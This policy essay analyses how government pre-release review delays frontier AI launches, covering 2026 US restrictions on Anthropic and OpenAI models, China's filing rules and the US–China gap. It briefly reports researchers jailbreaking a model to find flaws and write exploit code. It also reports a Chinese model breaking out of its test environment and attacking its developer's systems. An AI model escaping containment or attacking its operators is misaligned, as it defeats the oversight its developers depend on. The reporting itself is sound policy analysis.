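| 90-day review | None | 90 days | None |

A company's own final tests probably overlap with a smaller share of a long review than of a short one. If Larch's final tests take 15 days, they cover half of a 30-day review but only a sixth of a 90-day one. The longer review would then delay Larch by 75 days instead of 15, five times as long. This helps explain why companies cared so much about the length of the review in the June 2026 executive order.

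The estimate leaves out some possible delays. Larch may have to wait while officials finish testing another company's model. If officials test an early version, they may need to repeat the tests after Larch adds its safeguards. Larch will also need time to fix any serious flaw they find, though it would presumably have wanted to do so anyway.

### Do the delays add up?

While officials review one model, Larch's researchers can work on the next. If the review doesn't slow their work, every model comes out 15 days late and Larch's lead stays at 75 days, however many models it releases.

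The losses grow if a late release also slows later work. Larch might need income from the new model to pay for its next training run, or feedback from customers to improve it. Its best engineers might be busy answering officials' questions. Suppose a fifth of each 15-day delay carries over to every later model. The sixth model would then be 30 days late, with 15 days from its own review and three from each of the five before it. With 45-day delays, the sixth model would be 90 days late and Larch would have no lead left.

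Nobody has measured how much a delay from pre-release review helps foreign competitors. The effect is probably small if the rule applies only to public releases, because Larch's staff can use the finished model while officials test it. It would be larger under the proposed SAFE AI Act, which also covers internal use.

### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government held back new models from two companies, which gives some evidence of what a delay does.

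Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos, to defend computer systems. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later account explain that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its customers' nationalities.

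The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

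Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the result had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). If Anthropic's tests were right, the government cut off foreigners' access to an American model because of a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

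On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, but the wider group of Mythos partners still had to wait for access.

On 24 June, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI released the model's most powerful version, Sol, to roughly 20 partners on 26 June. CAISI evaluated it, and OpenAI opened it to the public on 9 July, Quartz (2026) reported. If OpenAI would otherwise have released Sol to the public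 on 26 June, the government's request delayed the release by about 13 days.

Anthropic lost a fifth of its lead and OpenAI about a seventh, if each lead was 90 days. But Anthropic's loss came from a recall, after officials had already had a chance to test the model. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards. The recall may also have slowed research, since Anthropic's foreign employees could not use its best models.

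### What the restrictions cost

Investors quickly decided that Chinese developers would benefit. Shares in Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) rose by more than 30 per cent on 15 June, the first trading day after the order, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Zhipu was about to publish an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and said that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time", Quartz (2026) reported. Shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose by 7.4 per cent.

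The effect on customers is harder to measure. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week it released Fable to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June. Zhipu's share rose from a reported zero to 6.7 per cent, although the post's daily figures suggest that it began at nearly 2 per cent.

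The shutdown cannot explain all of this. GLM-5.2 came out days after the order and cost a tenth as much as Fable, so it would probably have attracted customers anyway. Anthropic's share had been 19.1 per cent the week before Fable's launch, so about half of the later fall reversed a one-week gain. Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter.

Price remained a problem for Fable after it returned. It accounted for only 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from business customers in a sample of 70,000 companies, Gizmodo reported in August. Fable cost $50 per million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes), compared with $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 per cent in the quarter when it released GPT-5.6 to the public after a 13-day delay, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the programmer Willison (2026). An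 earlier launch might have earned OpenAI more, but the delay evidently did not drive its customers away.

The loss of trust abroad may last longer. Institutions in about 15 countries had used an earlier version of Mythos. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to consider non-American models, including Chinese ones. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that people had always known they depended on American technology but had never experienced "the kill switch".

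American businesses were talking more about open models, according to Fortune (2026), and the most capable of these were Chinese. But a business that adopts a Chinese model may damage its reputation, or lose access if the US government bans the model.

### A surprise order compared with a published rule

The order did much of its damage because nobody could have planned for it. A developer that knows a year ahead about a 30-day review can schedule its tests and tell customers when to expect the model, but Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

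| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Published 30-day review | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer finds out | Three days after release | At least two days before release | Before training | Before training |
| Whom it affects | One company | One company | Every developer above the threshold | Every developer above the threshold |
| Public standard | None | None | Yes | Yes, for what to report |
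| Days lost | 18, plus a day to restore access | About 13 | 15, if half overlaps | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI objected more to the process than to testing itself. Anthropic still supported a power to block unsafe models, but wanted it to follow a transparent process set out in law. It warned that requiring every company to recall models over such narrow flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) complained that the restrictions kept the company's best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. After the general release, Altman described his dealings with officials more warmly, as a "collaborative back and forth". Representative Lori Trahan complained that there was no law, process or oversight.

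Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A rule based on such a scale could give officials grounds to act on a serious jailbreak, and developers could see which ones would not lead to a recall.

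Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July the government was still choosing which companies could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary.

Unlike the June restrictions, a published rule delays every new model. Four 15-day delays a year add up to 60 days, more than either company lost in June, even if none of that time carries over to later models. The June case is therefore good evidence against surprise orders, but it does not show that a predictable review would cause little delay.

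### What Chinese developers must do before a launch

China has required its own pre-launch checks since August 2023. If a public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess its security and file with regulators before launching it (Covington, 2023). Officials interpret this broadly. According to a guide on Mondaq, the same wording in an older rule covers, in practice, virtually every product that lets users interact online.

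Chinese companies, like American ones, persuaded officials to narrow the rules. China's first draft of its generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required an assessment from every provider. Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime objected, as did government research institutes. Three months later, the regulator limited the assessment to services that might sway public opinion and exempted those not offered to the public in China, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

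By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local officials had separately registered another 955 apps and features built on models that other companies had already filed. Regulators are evidently letting many services through, since 133 of the filings were completed in the previous two months, more than two a day. But the announcement does not include the number of companies that regulators refused, or that changed their models to get approval.

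ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two experts' views on whether China's pre-release review amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports, citing lawyers, that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local officials. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators began treating registration more like a licence. They may be describing different periods or different companies.

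China's process can take longer than the American review. *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, by AppInChina, a company that helps businesses comply, says a related filing for algorithms typically takes up to 40 working days, or about 56 calendar days. If half of that time overlaps with a developer's own tests, the developer loses 28 days, nearly twice as many as Larch loses to a 30-day review.

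However, the Chinese process mainly checks for different dangers. The government's priority is control of information, and services must not contradict "core socialist values", according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Developers' pre-launch duties are lighter for other risks. A Chinese company might take weeks to make its chatbot avoid banned political subjects, which would delay the company but teach it little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

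The rules probably slow Chinese developers less abroad than at home. Because they cover services for the public in China, a developer could apparently offer a model to foreign customers before finishing its filing. Regulators recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, so developers may be able to upgrade many models without repeating the process. The claim that Chinese rivals face no delay is therefore wrong for new chatbots launched in China, though it may be nearly right for open-weight models downloaded abroad.

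Chinese developers may be becoming more cautious about releasing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models by July 2026. In December, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had adopted a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model after finding that the model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own systems. Ma's newspaper, the Global Times, is state-run and has reason to make Chinese companies look responsible. But if these policies last, Chinese developers will delay some releases for the same reasons as American ones.

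Chinese developers also have duties after launch. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's highest court has said providers of AI software are liable for harm if they were at fault, and that, according to an official commentary, more autonomous systems require more care. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that officials have stepped up enforcement, particularly of the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

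### How far behind is China?

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which roughly captures the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

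| Comparison | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, December 2026 | About three months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | Four months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 and the frontier, by DeepSeek's own estimate | Three to six months | Gordon |
| Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | Six to seven months | Epoch AI |

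The 90-day lead in the Larch example is therefore realistic for general ability but too short for hacking, the ability the June order covers. These estimates also leave out unreleased models, so a review can make the public gap look smaller even though the American company's best internal model is as far ahead as before.

China's main disadvantage is computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and announced further limits in November 2026. Chinese developers make up for this partly through distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is appealing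 because a team can pay for one difficult answer and reuse it many times.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Distillation cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities, and it does not remove the need for powerful chips. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that several prominent American companies have also built products on Chinese open models.

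If the American official is right, a review shortens the lead by less than the simple estimate suggests. A Chinese developer cannot easily distil a model before the public can use it, so delaying Larch's release by 15 days also delays the copy. If half of a rival's progress depends on copying, Larch's lead shrinks by about seven or eight days. People who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason to worry about a short review. Larch may still lose customers who choose another model while they wait.

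### Does a faster release make a country safer?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that even if countries are in an AI race, weaker rules would not make them more secure, because leads in AI disappear quickly, good rules need not slow innovation, and unsafe models create new threats to the country that releases them.

To show how quickly a lead can disappear, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentages can mislead because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, but more recent estimates of the gap in months also show a short lead. A three-month lead is less valuable than a three-year one, so a country should give up less safety to keep it. But a 45-day delay uses up half of a 90-day lead and only 4 per cent of a three-year one, so slow reviews do more harm when the lead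 is short.

His evidence that rules don't have to hurt innovation comes largely from environmental law. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is weak evidence about frontier models because a carmaker can adapt to an emissions limit over several years, while an AI model may be out of date in months.

His argument about security is stronger. He argues that weak rules make cyberattacks and large-scale misinformation easier in the near term and could later put biological weapons within reach of small groups. In the longer term, a race could lead companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. Being ahead of China does not protect Americans from these dangers. For example, a 90-day lead over the closest Chinese model would do little for the victims if Larch released a model that helped someone spread a pathogen.

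Abiri also argues that countries provoke each other into dropping their safeguards. If the United States abandoned a 30-day review and China responded by abandoning one that delayed its developers just as long, the American lead would still be 90 days, but people in both countries would be using less thoroughly tested models. However, China might keep its current review whatever the United States did, because that review exists largely to control political speech. The United States would then gain a few days.

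A lead also gives a company time for a review. If Larch is 90 days ahead, it can let officials test its model, give power companies time to repair the flaws the model finds, and still release it first. A review that outlasts the lead gives much less protection, because by then attackers can download a Chinese model that does the same things. Kimi K2.7 had apparently caught up on the flaws in Amazon's report before the Commerce Department acted.

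Whether the remaining delay is worthwhile depends on what reviews find. If officials discover one serious flaw for every 20 models they review, and each review delays a release by 15 days, each discovery requires a total of 300 days of delay, spread over 20 releases. That would be worthwhile if the flaw could help someone start an epidemic, but not if it were as minor as Anthropic believed Amazon's jailbreak to be.
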